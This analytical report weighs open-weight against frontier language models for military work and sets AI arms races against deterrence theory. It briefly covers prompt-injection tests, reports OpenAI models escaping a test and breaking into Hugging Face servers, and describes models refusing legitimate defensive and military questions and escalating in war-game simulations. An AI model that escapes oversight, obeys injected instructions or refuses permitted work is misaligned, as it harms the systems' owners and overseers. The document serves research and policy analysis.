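Military question-answering has the most direct evidence. FitzGerald and colleagues compared EdgeRunner 20B, their military version of gpt-oss-20b, with GPT-5 on four sets of questions. Their company sells the system, so it had an interest in the result. Both models answered in their own words, and a third model, derived from Llama, graded the answers against reference answers from official doctrine. The researchers repeated the comparison at low, medium and high reasoning settings, which control how much a model reasons before answering.

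The table, calculated from their published figures, shows how many more or fewer errors EdgeRunner 20B made than GPT-5 at the same setting.

| Subject | Questions | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mainly infantry | 180 | 5% fewer | 27% fewer | 35% fewer (significant) |
| Battlefield medicine | 446 | 8% fewer | 32% more | 69% more (significant) |
| Cyber operations | 142 | 24% more | 39% more | 9% fewer |
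| General military knowledge | 5,000 | 5% more (significant) | 5% fewer (significant) | 5% fewer (significant) |

Only the five results marked "significant" are unlikely to be due to chance by the usual statistical standard. EdgeRunner 20B did better on three of them and GPT-5 on two. FitzGerald and colleagues count the other seven as ties, although some of the differences are large.

The medical results are the most worrying, because a medic treating a casualty has little room for mistakes and this is where the small model, EdgeRunner 20B, did worst at the high reasoning setting. It made more errors at higher reasoning settings, while GPT-5 made fewer, though the margins of error are wide.

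The company published only relative errors, which makes the results hard to use. A third more errors could mean 4 wrong answers in 100 instead of 3, or 40 instead of 30. A commander might accept a model with a 4% error rate but not one with a 40% error rate. American service members and civil servants can ask to audit the secret questions.

GPT-5 still scored about six points higher than the small adapted model on the South Korean team's defence test, but larger open-weight models have since caught up with GPT-5 in general ability. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5 scored 150.0, a difference well within the margin of error. A ministry with a suitable server could therefore probably match GPT-5's results on doctrine with a downloaded model, and exceed them by adding retrieval from its own manuals.

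A model may also refuse a question that it could answer. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) describes three sets of realistic military questions that current models are likely to refuse. The paper distinguishes answers that deflect the question from those in which the model lacks the information. A model that deflects needs different training or instructions, while one that lacks the information needs more facts. Some of GPT-5's errors on the EdgeRunner questions may have been refusals, which would be weak evidence of what it knows.

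### Translation, summaries and open sources

Near-frontier models can readily translate between widely spoken languages, though none of the military tests above measures this. Their translations are likely to be worse for dialects and languages with little written text, and for slang, code words and garbled speech. A wrong translation can read as smoothly as a correct one, and the analyst who asked for it usually can't check it against the original. Comparing translations from two models can reveal possible errors, but models trained on similar data may make the same mistake. A linguist still needs to check any passage that an important decision depends on.

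Summarising reports is similar, except that the analyst can read the original if there is time. The most serious errors are often omissions, because a reader can't tell from the summary that the model left out a warning. The US Army found the open model T0 useful for this work as early as 2022, and current models are far better. They still make mistakes in longer office work. On GDP.pdf, a knowledge-work test in Artificial Analysis's index, even the best model, Meta's closed Muse Wonder, fully passed only 33% of the time.

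A model can extract facts from open sources by reading news reports or social media and recording who did what, where and when. Analysts can easily spot-check this work if the software stores the original sentence beside each fact. But the model can't reliably tell whether the source is true, and a rival may have planted it.

If a model works as an agent, with access to files and tools, a rival can also hide text in a document telling it to do something else. CAISI tested this by inserting such attacks into emails, calendar entries and documents. None of the publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI's software then searched for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 seemed to hold out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed ones. Open weights are a disadvantage here because a rival that learns which model a service uses can download the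 same file and practise attacking it unobserved.

### Maintenance and logistics

A language model can find the right procedure in a long manual, suggest likely causes for a fault and draft an order for parts. Open-weight models suit these jobs because the documents they retrieve supply most of the knowledge needed. Much supply paperwork is also repetitive, and Lambert expects open models to gain ground in repetitive automation generally (*My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Interconnects, 2026).

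There is little military evidence. FitzGerald and colleagues say a small local model can match a cloud model on vehicle maintenance, but they had not tested this and were still preparing test sets for vehicles and aircraft. Their 5,000 general questions drew on logistics publications and so tested knowledge of supply rules, but a model that knows the rules may not be able to keep a brigade supplied.

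A wrong part number or torque setting can ground or damage an aircraft, so technicians need to see the manual page that supports each of a language model's answers. Ordinary statistical software is mainly the right tool for predicting how many spare parts a unit will use next month. A language model can make that software easier to use, but it can't make up for inaccurate stock records.

### Software

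Open-weight models write useful code, but how they compare with closed models depends heavily on the test. In Artificial Analysis's results, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, higher than every closed model. On FrontierCode 2.0, which has 132 private tasks from real software projects, the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 28%, compared with 46% for Claude Opus 5.5.

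FrontierCode is probably closer to the work of maintaining a large military system. A change passes only if the project's maintainer would accept it, and one serious fault reduces the attempt's score to zero. PortBench is also relevant because armed forces need to move old programs to newer languages. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

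A programmer can use an open-weight model for scripts, data conversion and small repairs, since it is usually easy to run the result and see whether it works. Large changes need much more review. The best closed model failed on more than half of the FrontierCode tasks, so better models would reduce the review needed but not eliminate it.

### Plans, war games and simulated crises

Staff officers spend a lot of time putting plans into standard formats, and a language model can produce a first draft quickly. It can also list alternatives and look for missing sections or contradictory timings. There is no good public evidence on whether the plans it drafts are sound. FitzGerald and colleagues mention synthesizing military plans as another use for their model, but none of their four test sets measured it.

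A plan also has to be lawful. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 commercial models on 519 prompts based on the law of war, rules of engagement and the US military's ethics regulation. The prompts fall into 12 categories organised around a standard account of military decisions as observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The paper reports "critical gaps". Knowing the rules would not be enough, because a lawyer reviewing a strike also has to judge whether the facts are right.

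Mistakes matter less in war games, where a model can write varied scenarios, play many minor roles and record what happened. But experiments with simulated crises show a problem with using a model to stand in for a real leader or advise one.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues put copies of the same model in charge of eight imaginary countries and let them choose actions, from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack, over 14 turns. They tested five models this way, including the open-weight Llama 2. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, often through arms races, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The experiment had no human players for comparison, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

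*Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparter and colleagues, compared the choices of national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China with those of teams simulated by language models. The choices were broadly similar, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices depended on the instructions and the model used. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. That is a serious defect in a war game, where the point is often to see how different kinds of leader might react.

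More capable models have not solved the problem. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had three newer closed models, including GPT-5.2, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models reasoned in sophisticated ways about deception and each other's intentions, but none ever chose to withdraw or accommodate its opponent, even under severe pressure.

These games are artificial, and a model may behave differently when it advises a human who can question it. It may also have treated the crisis as a story, where escalation is more likely than in real life. Still, the problem seems to come more from the models' inclinations than from their reasoning, so frontier training would not necessarily help. An army could instead train an open-weight model further on examples of restraint, which might help, but it would have to check that the model still showed restraint in unfamiliar crises.

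### Working on small devices without a connection

A small open-weight model can answer questions on a laptop when no radio link is working. EdgeRunner 20B showed no clear loss of general ability from its military training, except on school mathematics at the low reasoning setting. But its general ability was limited before that training. Even gpt-oss-120b, the larger model in the same family, scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5.

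Speed is a second limit. FitzGerald and colleagues describe a user who gives a model 25 longer tasks each workday, such as researching an intelligence briefing. They assume the model reads about 628,000 tokens and writes 22,000 per task, over 15 steps. At the speeds they measured for gpt-oss-20b, a MacBook Air would need about 45 minutes per task, or more than 18 hours for all 25. A desktop computer with a powerful graphics card would finish them in about an hour. Software that stores text from earlier steps could reduce the reading time considerably, but very long inputs would slow the model down.

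FitzGerald and colleagues estimate that the same work would cost $6,273 per user per year with GPT-5, compared with $249 for ordinary questions. For three million Pentagon staff, the total would be about $19 billion instead of $750 million, although few of them would use a model so heavily. The researchers treat a local model as free to run once the user has a computer, which leaves out electricity and the cost of buying faster machines. Soldiers on patrol also have limited battery power. For now, small devices are suited to short questions, while longer work is better done on a server at a headquarters.

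### A judgement on each task

These judgements are for the best open-weight models of late 2026 on a suitable server, except in the last row.

| Task | Good enough now? | Quality of the evidence | What still fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Yes, for common languages | Weak for military text | Rare languages, slang, undetected errors |
| Summarising reports | Yes, with the originals at hand | Moderate | Omissions |
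| Extracting facts from open sources | Yes, with spot checks | Moderate | Planted falsehoods and hidden instructions |
| Questions on doctrine | Yes, with retrieval | Fairly good, but partly from a seller | Refusals, medical errors |
| Maintenance and logistics | Probably, for manuals and paperwork | Weak | Wrong details, poor stock records |
| Software | Yes for small jobs, often not for large ones | Good, from civilian tests | Long tasks, changes to large systems |
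| War-game simulation | Yes for scenarios and minor roles | Moderate | Realistic behaviour by leaders |
| Drafting plans | Only as a first draft | Weak | Tactical and legal judgement |
| Advising leaders in a crisis | No | Moderate, from simulations | Escalation, also in closed models |
| Small devices without a connection | Yes, for short questions | Fairly good, but from a seller | Speed, medicine, long tasks |

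### What holds adoption back

For office work, the model itself is probably no longer the main obstacle. The official's complaint to Vincent about GenAI.mil, for example, was that staff could not link it to their email or other software.

Data is another obstacle, because a model can search only the reports that someone has collected in a readable form and marked with who may see them. Staff have to repeat some of this work on each isolated network, which also needs its own server to run a large model.

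Permissions matter more as models start to act on their own. A system that only answers questions can mislead its user, but an agent that orders parts or changes files can do damage before anyone notices. Whether the model is open or closed, officers have to decide what the agent is allowed to do and who is responsible for its mistakes.

Trust depends on testing, and armed forces could do much more of it at little cost. The EdgeRunner comparison used fewer than 6,000 questions. A ministry could write its own questions, keep them from suppliers, and report absolute error rates to its users. It could then compare how well its current open-weight model and a closed model it might buy do the ministry's actual work.

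Model quality still matters for some of this work. Lambert writes in Interconnects that many people, including him, still pay for the most intelligent model even though open models have improved. The test results suggest that a stronger model helps most with long tasks and difficult code, where a user can't easily correct a weaker one at every step.

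## Which national security tasks may need frontier models?

Open-weight models can already do most of the routine work, but cyber operations, code-breaking, weapons research and AI research may need frontier models. The case is strongest for code-breaking. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In the other three fields, either an older model with more computing power or more people can often do the same job a little later, or there is too little public evidence to tell.

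### A test for frontier-only tasks

A frontier model may do a task better without being necessary for it. A task is frontier-only if it meets two conditions:

- A lead of a few months over a rival's model changes the outcome.
- A state with an older model can't make up the difference with more computing or more human labour.

The relevant lead is that of frontier models over the best open-weight models, which was three to six months in most of the 2026 comparisons and longer on private tests. Translating captured documents does not meet the second condition, because linguists can correct a weaker model's mistakes.

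One way to use more computing power is to run the older model many times on one problem and keep any attempt that works. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). If each attempt has only a 0.01% chance, reaching 87% takes about 20,000 attempts. Real models do worse because they tend to repeat their mistakes. The method also requires an easy way to recognise a correct answer, which exists for breaking a code but not for judging a rival's intentions.

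The advantage a state gains from a lead in AI can last longer than the lead itself. A state that is ahead for three months could copy a rival's secret files in that time and learn from them for years. The table gives a judgement on each task.

| Task | Does a few months' lead change the outcome? | Can computing or labour make up for an older model? | Is the advantage lasting or brief? |
|---|---|---|---|
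| Cyber operations | Sometimes | Often | Brief for each flaw, but stolen data stays stolen |
| Cryptography | Yes, if it produces a usable attack | For faster code, yes; for new mathematics, probably not | Lasting for messages already recorded, brief for new ones once users change their encryption |
| Weapons science and engineering | Rarely, on public evidence | Probably for routine work, otherwise unknown | Probably brief |
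| AI research | Possibly | Partly | Lasting only if the lead compounds |

### Cyber operations

AI models found software flaws in 2026 much faster than people could fix them. By mid-November, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

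Anthropic's Claude Mythos was the first model to alarm officials, and Anthropic and the Trump administration tried to restrict access to it. However, Klare (2026) recounts in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that experts soon realised other companies, including some in China, had similar capabilities or would have them shortly. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, warned that Beijing might be closer to its own Mythos than many American policymakers hoped.

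Moonshot's own figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro support that warning. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model scored 90.5% on a hacking test before Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its training and 81% afterwards, compared with 33% for its predecessor. The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but took away only about a sixth of its gain over the predecessor.

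Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside Moonshot could check Kimi's figures at launch, because the company published the weights later. The figures also come without a frontier model's score on the same test, so they don't show how far behind Kimi is. The AI Security Institute's estimate of a four-to-five-month lag on narrow cyber tasks is a better guide to that gap.

According to Maier, Kimi K3.1 Pro differs from its predecessor mainly in the training after the original run. Most of the jump from 33% therefore probably came from that later training, which used substantially more reinforcement learning than before. A state with good records of cyberattacks could presumably restore some of what Moonshot removed. It is unclear how much computing this would take, since reinforcement learning on that scale takes far more than ordinary fine-tuning.

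A weaker model can also be more useful than a stronger one that refuses the work. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, writes that the safety controls of commercial models blocked Hugging Face's investigators because the evidence included real attack commands. The investigators instead ran their own copy of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which helped them reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days.

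Ondrejka is the technology chief of a company that sells planning software to military commands, and he acknowledges that the company would benefit from the access rules he proposes. Still, the case shows that a near-frontier model was good enough for a serious defensive investigation. Intelligence agencies are less likely to face such refusals because they can negotiate special terms with suppliers.

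Cyber operations sometimes meet the first condition, because a state that finds a flaw months before anyone else can enter a network it otherwise could not. They often fail the second. Skilled people found flaws long before language models did, and software can easily check whether a suspected flaw is real, so repeated attempts with an older model work well. Repeated attempts work less well in long operations against a well-defended network, because one mistake can alert the defender and the attacker may not get a second attempt.

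A flaw is useless against a system once its owner has installed a fix, but fixes come slowly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covers a VulnCheck review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% had a recorded fix. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of all recorded flaws, according to VulnCheck, though that figure would miss most secret use by states.

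A lead in cyber operations therefore gives a state a series of brief advantages, and the state has to stay ahead to keep gaining new ones. If frontier training stopped everywhere, defenders could keep running the last models trained on their own software and fixing the flaws they found, so an attacker with an equally good model would gradually have fewer left to find.

### Cryptography

A break in a widely used form of encryption could expose millions of systems at once, even if their software has no mistakes. RSA, one of the most common methods, relies on a public number that is the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who finds the two primes can read messages meant for the number's owner or forge the owner's digital signature, which proves who sent a message. Finding the primes from their product is extremely hard when the number is large. Most current systems use numbers of 2,048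 bits or more, while some older ones still use 1,024.

Google DeepMind's work on 1,024-bit RSA is a good example of what computing and labour can replace. The Russian-language report *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) describes how two AI agents repeated a known laboratory attack that forges a signature. The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code and ran 336 experiments without human debugging. They reduced the computation from 1,380 years on a single processor core to 391 years. The gain came mainly from better code and organisation, not from a new way to break RSA.

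An earlier team's experiment took five months, while DeepMind's agents needed less than four days. But the final computation took 3.2 days on up to 300,000 cores, and the older, slower code would have taken only about 11 days on the same machines. A state could make up that difference by waiting about a week longer or buying more processors. The attack also requires about four billion requests to the device that holds the key, and few real devices would answer that many.

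DeepMind's other results are more like new mathematics. One method would factor each 1,024-bit key with about 30 times less computing, after preparatory work that takes about as much computing as breaking one key the old way. Breaking 100 keys would then take about as much computing as breaking 4.3 keys the old way. A spy agency would save a great deal if it had many old keys to break, but nothing if it had only one. The method exists only on paper so far. The agents' work also produced a forgery method that DeepMind estimates is 1,600 times faster for short inputs, though nobody has run it at a realistic size. Few states could match a gain that large by buying computers.

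None of this threatens 2,048-bit keys, which *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) describes as still secure. Factoring records also show that other methods can come close to AI-assisted ones. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics chips to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit challenge number. The previous record, for a 260-digit number, was 16 days old. Scientific American found that its holder had apparently not used AI, though he gave few details of his method.

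The attack on HAWK is better evidence that a frontier model can do what human labour had not. HAWK was a digital signature method designed to resist future quantum computers, and the US standards agency NIST was considering adopting it. Birch (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in its mathematics in July 2026. The model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours and used around $100,000 of computing.

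For the smallest test version of HAWK, the work needed to recover a secret key fell from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the method. The person running the experiment had no particularly relevant expertise and contributed only project management, according to *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost*.

A state could, however, do more than expert review by a handful of academics. A large code-breaking agency might have found the symmetry and kept it secret. It is unclear whether an older model could have found it with many more attempts. Anyone could now try this with an open-weight model released before July 2026, whereas a later model's training data may include the published answer. This would be one of the cheapest ways to test whether code-breaking really needs a frontier model.

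Mythos Preview's other result that month was an improved attack on a deliberately weakened version of the standard cipher AES. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green judged the two results to be of very different quality.

The findings that followed appear more serious, but far less about them is public. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026), the companies said they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption used on the internet. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. They are withholding their methods and plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

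VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials had briefed Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common cryptographic methods. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes both his warning and British officials' view that there is no immediate threat.

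The companies found the weaknesses separately, within months of each other, which suggests that leads in this field are short, at least among frontier developers. A third company with a similar model might well find them too. This is weaker evidence about a state using public weights, which might have to wait until an open-weight model reached the same level.

The benefit of a short lead could nevertheless last for years. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Better encryption can protect future messages but not copies that a rival has already recorded. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, adds that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. A state that was first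 to break an old encryption method could also keep this secret so that others kept using the method.

For new messages, the advantage ends when users change their encryption. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that American national security systems face a deadline on 1 January and that researchers expect attacks to improve. The replacements may not stay safe either. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind two of the new standards. The attack is faster than known methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses, but Anthropic said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in that mathematics (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*).

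### Weapons science and engineering

Mathematics results from 2026 suggest that frontier models could help with hard problems in weapons science. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours (Live Science, 2026, *"Why would you ruin your career?"*). Engineers use the same equations to study the air around a missile or the water around a submarine.

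The proof itself does not help them build a better missile. It shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under certain conditions, whereas engineers need good approximate answers for real shapes and materials. A computer can also check every step of a proof, which is not possible for most weapons work. Engineers have to build and test a new alloy or engine, and a physical test can take months no matter which model suggested the design.

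This makes the first condition hard to meet. Suppose a new aircraft takes ten years from first design to service, and a frontier model cuts a one-year design stage to six months, so the air force gets the aircraft 5% sooner. A rival that waited six months for an equally good open-weight model could finish its design half a year later, and each country would then need nine years for testing and production. A lead might matter more for weapons that depend on software, such as jammers or drones, because an army can install an update in days.

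For much routine engineering, more computing power and staff can probably substitute for a frontier model. DeepMind's agents sped up a large calculation by improving its code, and similar agents could presumably speed up weapons simulations, but so could more processors. A laboratory could also train an open-weight model on its secret test results, and that data may help more than a few months of progress in the model.

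A new kind of discovery could be different. If a model found a much better way to detect submarines, for example, it could threaten the nuclear-armed submarines that states count on to survive an attack. HAWK shows that a model can find something experts have missed, though nobody has publicly shown an equivalent in weapons science. Governments would keep any such result secret, along with most failures, so outsiders can't tell how often frontier models have helped or whether an older model would have done as well.

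### AI research

A lead in AI research could compound, because better models help build still better ones, which in turn help with cyber operations, code-breaking and weapons. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how much of this research models can do. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Success rates in October ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

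These figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and researchers are less likely to hand over tasks that seem hopeless, so the figures don't show that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research. Even if agents did 46% of all the work instantly, the remaining 54% would take as long as before, so research would be at most about 1.85 times as fast (1/0.54). Many experiments also have to wait for chips. People can, by definition, do these tasks instead of the agents, but hiring enough good researchers is slow and expensive.

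AI progress shows signs of speeding up. The evaluation organisation METR calculated from OpenAI's data that the error of OpenAI's base models in predicting the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). AI assistance may be one cause, but more computing power or better data could produce the same pattern.

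Forecasts of AI progress differ widely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had been fairly sceptical, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). The researcher Ege Erdil gave only about a 20% chance that self-accelerating AI research would produce systems better than every human expert before 2029, and his median estimate for full automation was 2040 (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026).

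Whether a lead compounds depends on how quickly rivals copy it as well as on how much it speeds up research. In a simple model, a lead of L months changes each month by

change = k × L − c

Here k measures how much each month of lead speeds up the leader's research compared with the rival's, and c is the months of progress the rival gains each month by copying. If k is 0.02 and the rival copies nothing, a six-month lead grows to about 9.7 months after two years. If c is 0.2, the lead shrinks to about 3.5 months over the same period. Nobody has good estimates of k or c, but published papers, distillation, theft and staff who change employers all raise c.

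AI research may therefore be the most important task that requires frontier models, or it may hardly require them. A restraint on frontier training would also affect this task most directly. If both states kept to the restraint, agents could still look for better training methods, but neither state could use those methods to build a frontier model. The danger would come from a state that broke the agreement and began to compound its lead while others had stopped.

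### The NSA's wish for access, and the case against a lasting advantage

The NSA has acted as though frontier models matter a great deal. Klare explains that an executive order in June 2026 gave the agency the power to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", which developers may voluntarily submit for government review before release. NSPM-11 called for the most advanced models that same month. In August, a top official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta (2026). VandeHei reports that the administration has scrutinized unreleased models more than the public knew, and has rejected or pulled back several of them.

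Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. According to the Reuters account carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Anthropic's pause began in October and Google's work nearly stopped in November. The NSA is also considering rules that would let it see important findings first and require security clearances for sensitive work. The companies' statement of 5 December did not mention a pause, and VandeHei says it is unclear whether all the companies complied.

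Access to frontier models lets the agency find out what rivals may soon be able to do and use the models itself. The first benefit would shrink under an agreement that stopped frontier training everywhere, because there would be fewer new capabilities to prepare for. The second depends partly on whether a lead is worth having for its own sake.

The opposing case is that a lead in AI lasts only months, defenders patch their systems, and armed forces take years to field anything new. The short lead is well supported, since Mythos had likely competitors soon after Anthropic revealed it, and two companies found weaknesses in encryption at about the same time. Defenders do patch their systems eventually, but slowly enough to leave attackers plenty of time. Delays in fielding matter much more for aircraft and submarines than for spying, because an agency can use a software flaw or a broken code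 the day it gets one. Frontier models therefore seem most valuable for collecting intelligence, and losing that ability would be defence officials' strongest reason to resist limits on frontier training.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the government's right to decide how companies handle code-breaking research. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese laboratories were working on the same problems throughout, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of that lead.

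## Do states need enough AI capability, or more than their rivals?

For most of what armed forces do with language models, a state only needs a model that is good enough for the task, even if a rival has a better one. A translated document is just as useful if another country translates faster. In a smaller group of tasks, such as breaking into a defended network, the result depends partly on which side has the better model.

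A defence official can value AI capability for absolute sufficiency, which means having enough for one's own tasks whatever rivals have, or for relative advantage, which means having more than a rival. An official who cares mainly about sufficiency could accept an end to frontier training once existing models were good enough. One who cares mainly about advantage would agree only if the rival stopped too, and might still refuse if the terms gave up a lead.

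### The security dilemma

Political scientists have long argued about this choice. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained how states that only want to be safe can end up in an arms race, because many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. For example, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but the same ships could raid another country's coast or cut off its trade.

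Jervis emphasized how much a state would lose if it held back and its rival didn't. A state that could survive being exploited in this way can wait to see what its rival does, but one that a sudden attack could destroy has to respond to the first ambiguous sign of danger.

When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, they disagreed about how much harm a rival could do with a lead. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was large enough that a Soviet lead would not endanger it. Supporters thought that letting the Soviet Union get the bomb first would make catastrophe almost certain.

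The danger of falling behind a rival also depends on whether attack or defence is easier. If defence is much easier, Jervis argued, a state can accept forces far smaller than its rival's and be "indifferent to a wide range of the other's defense policies". If attack is easier, even a small disadvantage can be dangerous. He added that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are. Two defence ministries with the same models and the same intelligence could therefore disagree about whether it was safe to stop training.

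### The relative-gains debate

Realists, who emphasise that no world government protects states from each other, doubt that shared benefits are enough to produce agreements. The standard statement of this view is *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (Grieco 1988). In a passage that Lieshout quotes, Grieco argued that a state will reject or leave an agreement that brings it large benefits if it expects its partners to benefit more. Suppose an agreement to end frontier training saved the United States $200 billion a year and China $100 billion. Beijing might refuse to sign it, because Washington could spend the extra $100 billion on ships.

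Duncan Snidal and Robert Powell examined when this fear would prevent cooperation. Snidal found that it matters most when there are only two states. With more, a state that rejects a good deal with one rival may fall behind others that accept such deals. Powell focused on the losses a war would bring. A partner's larger gain is a serious threat if the partner can use it to attack successfully with few losses, and much less of one if war would ruin both sides.

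Grieco, Powell and Snidal answered one another in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. He thought Powell's model was constructive but left out other reasons why states care about relative gains.

Snidal's result is discouraging for an agreement on frontier training, because American and Chinese companies train nearly all of the strongest models and the negotiation would mostly be between those two states. Powell's result is more encouraging, because both countries have nuclear weapons and a war between them could destroy both. Which result matters more depends on whether a lead in AI could make such a war winnable.

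### Nuclear sufficiency

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case in which strategists argued that a state could have enough. In the late 1950s, supporters of minimum deterrence held that a modest number of missiles on submarines would prevent an attack, however many weapons the enemy built, because enough missiles would survive to destroy the attacker's cities. Richard Nixon said in 1969 that he preferred "sufficiency" to "superiority" to describe what the United States needed. Critics such as Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official, replied that a Soviet lead in large missiles could let Moscow take more risks in a crisis, even if each country could still destroy the other.

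Jervis supplied much of the reasoning behind sufficiency. He wrote that deterring a direct attack cost the United States less than 1% of its national output, and that most of this money paid for spare systems as insurance. If the Soviet Union spent heavily on weapons meant to destroy American missiles before launch, the United States could offset this by spending much less to protect those missiles. But he acknowledged that a state might look weak if it failed to match a rival's build-up.

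The United States and the Soviet Union each had more than 30,000 nuclear warheads at their peaks, far more than minimum deterrence required. Officials may therefore keep asking for more AI capability even when there is a good argument that they have enough.

The comparison with AI is also imperfect because a small nuclear force protects its owner by threatening retaliation, whereas a near-frontier model does not deter a rival from using a better one. A state with a weaker model would still rely on its nuclear weapons, or an ally's, to deter the worst things a rival might do with its lead.

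### A simple model of the two concerns

The following formula combines sufficiency and advantage:

value = min(a, 70) + 0.5 × (a − r)

Here a is a state's own AI capability and r is its rival's. The first term, the smaller of a and 70, represents sufficiency. Capability counts in full up to 70, where the state can do all its own tasks, and adds nothing more to this term after that. The second term represents advantage. It adds half a point for each point by which the state leads its rival, or subtracts half a point for each point by which it trails. The units are arbitrary, and the numbers only illustrate how the two concerns interact.

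| Case | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Value to leader | Value to follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep training | 100 | 90 | 75 | 65 |
| Both stop at the same level | 80 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| Only the leader stops | 80 | 90 | 65 | 75 |
| Both stop, and the leader keeps its lead | 80 | 70 | 75 | 65 |

If both keep training, for example, the leader gets 70 + 0.5 × 10 = 75 and the follower gets 70 − 0.5 × 10 = 65. They get the same values if they stop at 80 and 70. The extra 20 points each state gains from training change neither value, because both already have enough capability for their own tasks and the gap between them stays the same. Once both states reach 70, their values add up to 140, so one can gain only what the other loses.

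States can therefore lose little if they all show restraint, but a state that does so alone loses a lot. A leader that stops at 80 while its rival continues to 90 ends up with 65 instead of 75, because it has lost its lead even though it can still do all its own tasks.

The model also explains why the leader would ask to keep its lead. Stopping at equal levels would leave it with 70 points, 5 fewer than continuing the race. It might accept that if training were expensive or risky enough. If the expense and accident risk of going from 80 to 100 were equivalent to losing 6 points, continuing would leave the leader with 69, slightly less than it would get from an equal freeze. If they were equivalent to losing only 4 points, continuing would leave it with 71, and it would refuse the freeze.

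Both states would gain from a freeze that kept the gap between them if training cost anything, but the follower would push for equality. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that states have more reason to hold out for better terms when they expect an agreement to last. Such delay would be a particular problem for AI, because both sides could keep training while they negotiated.

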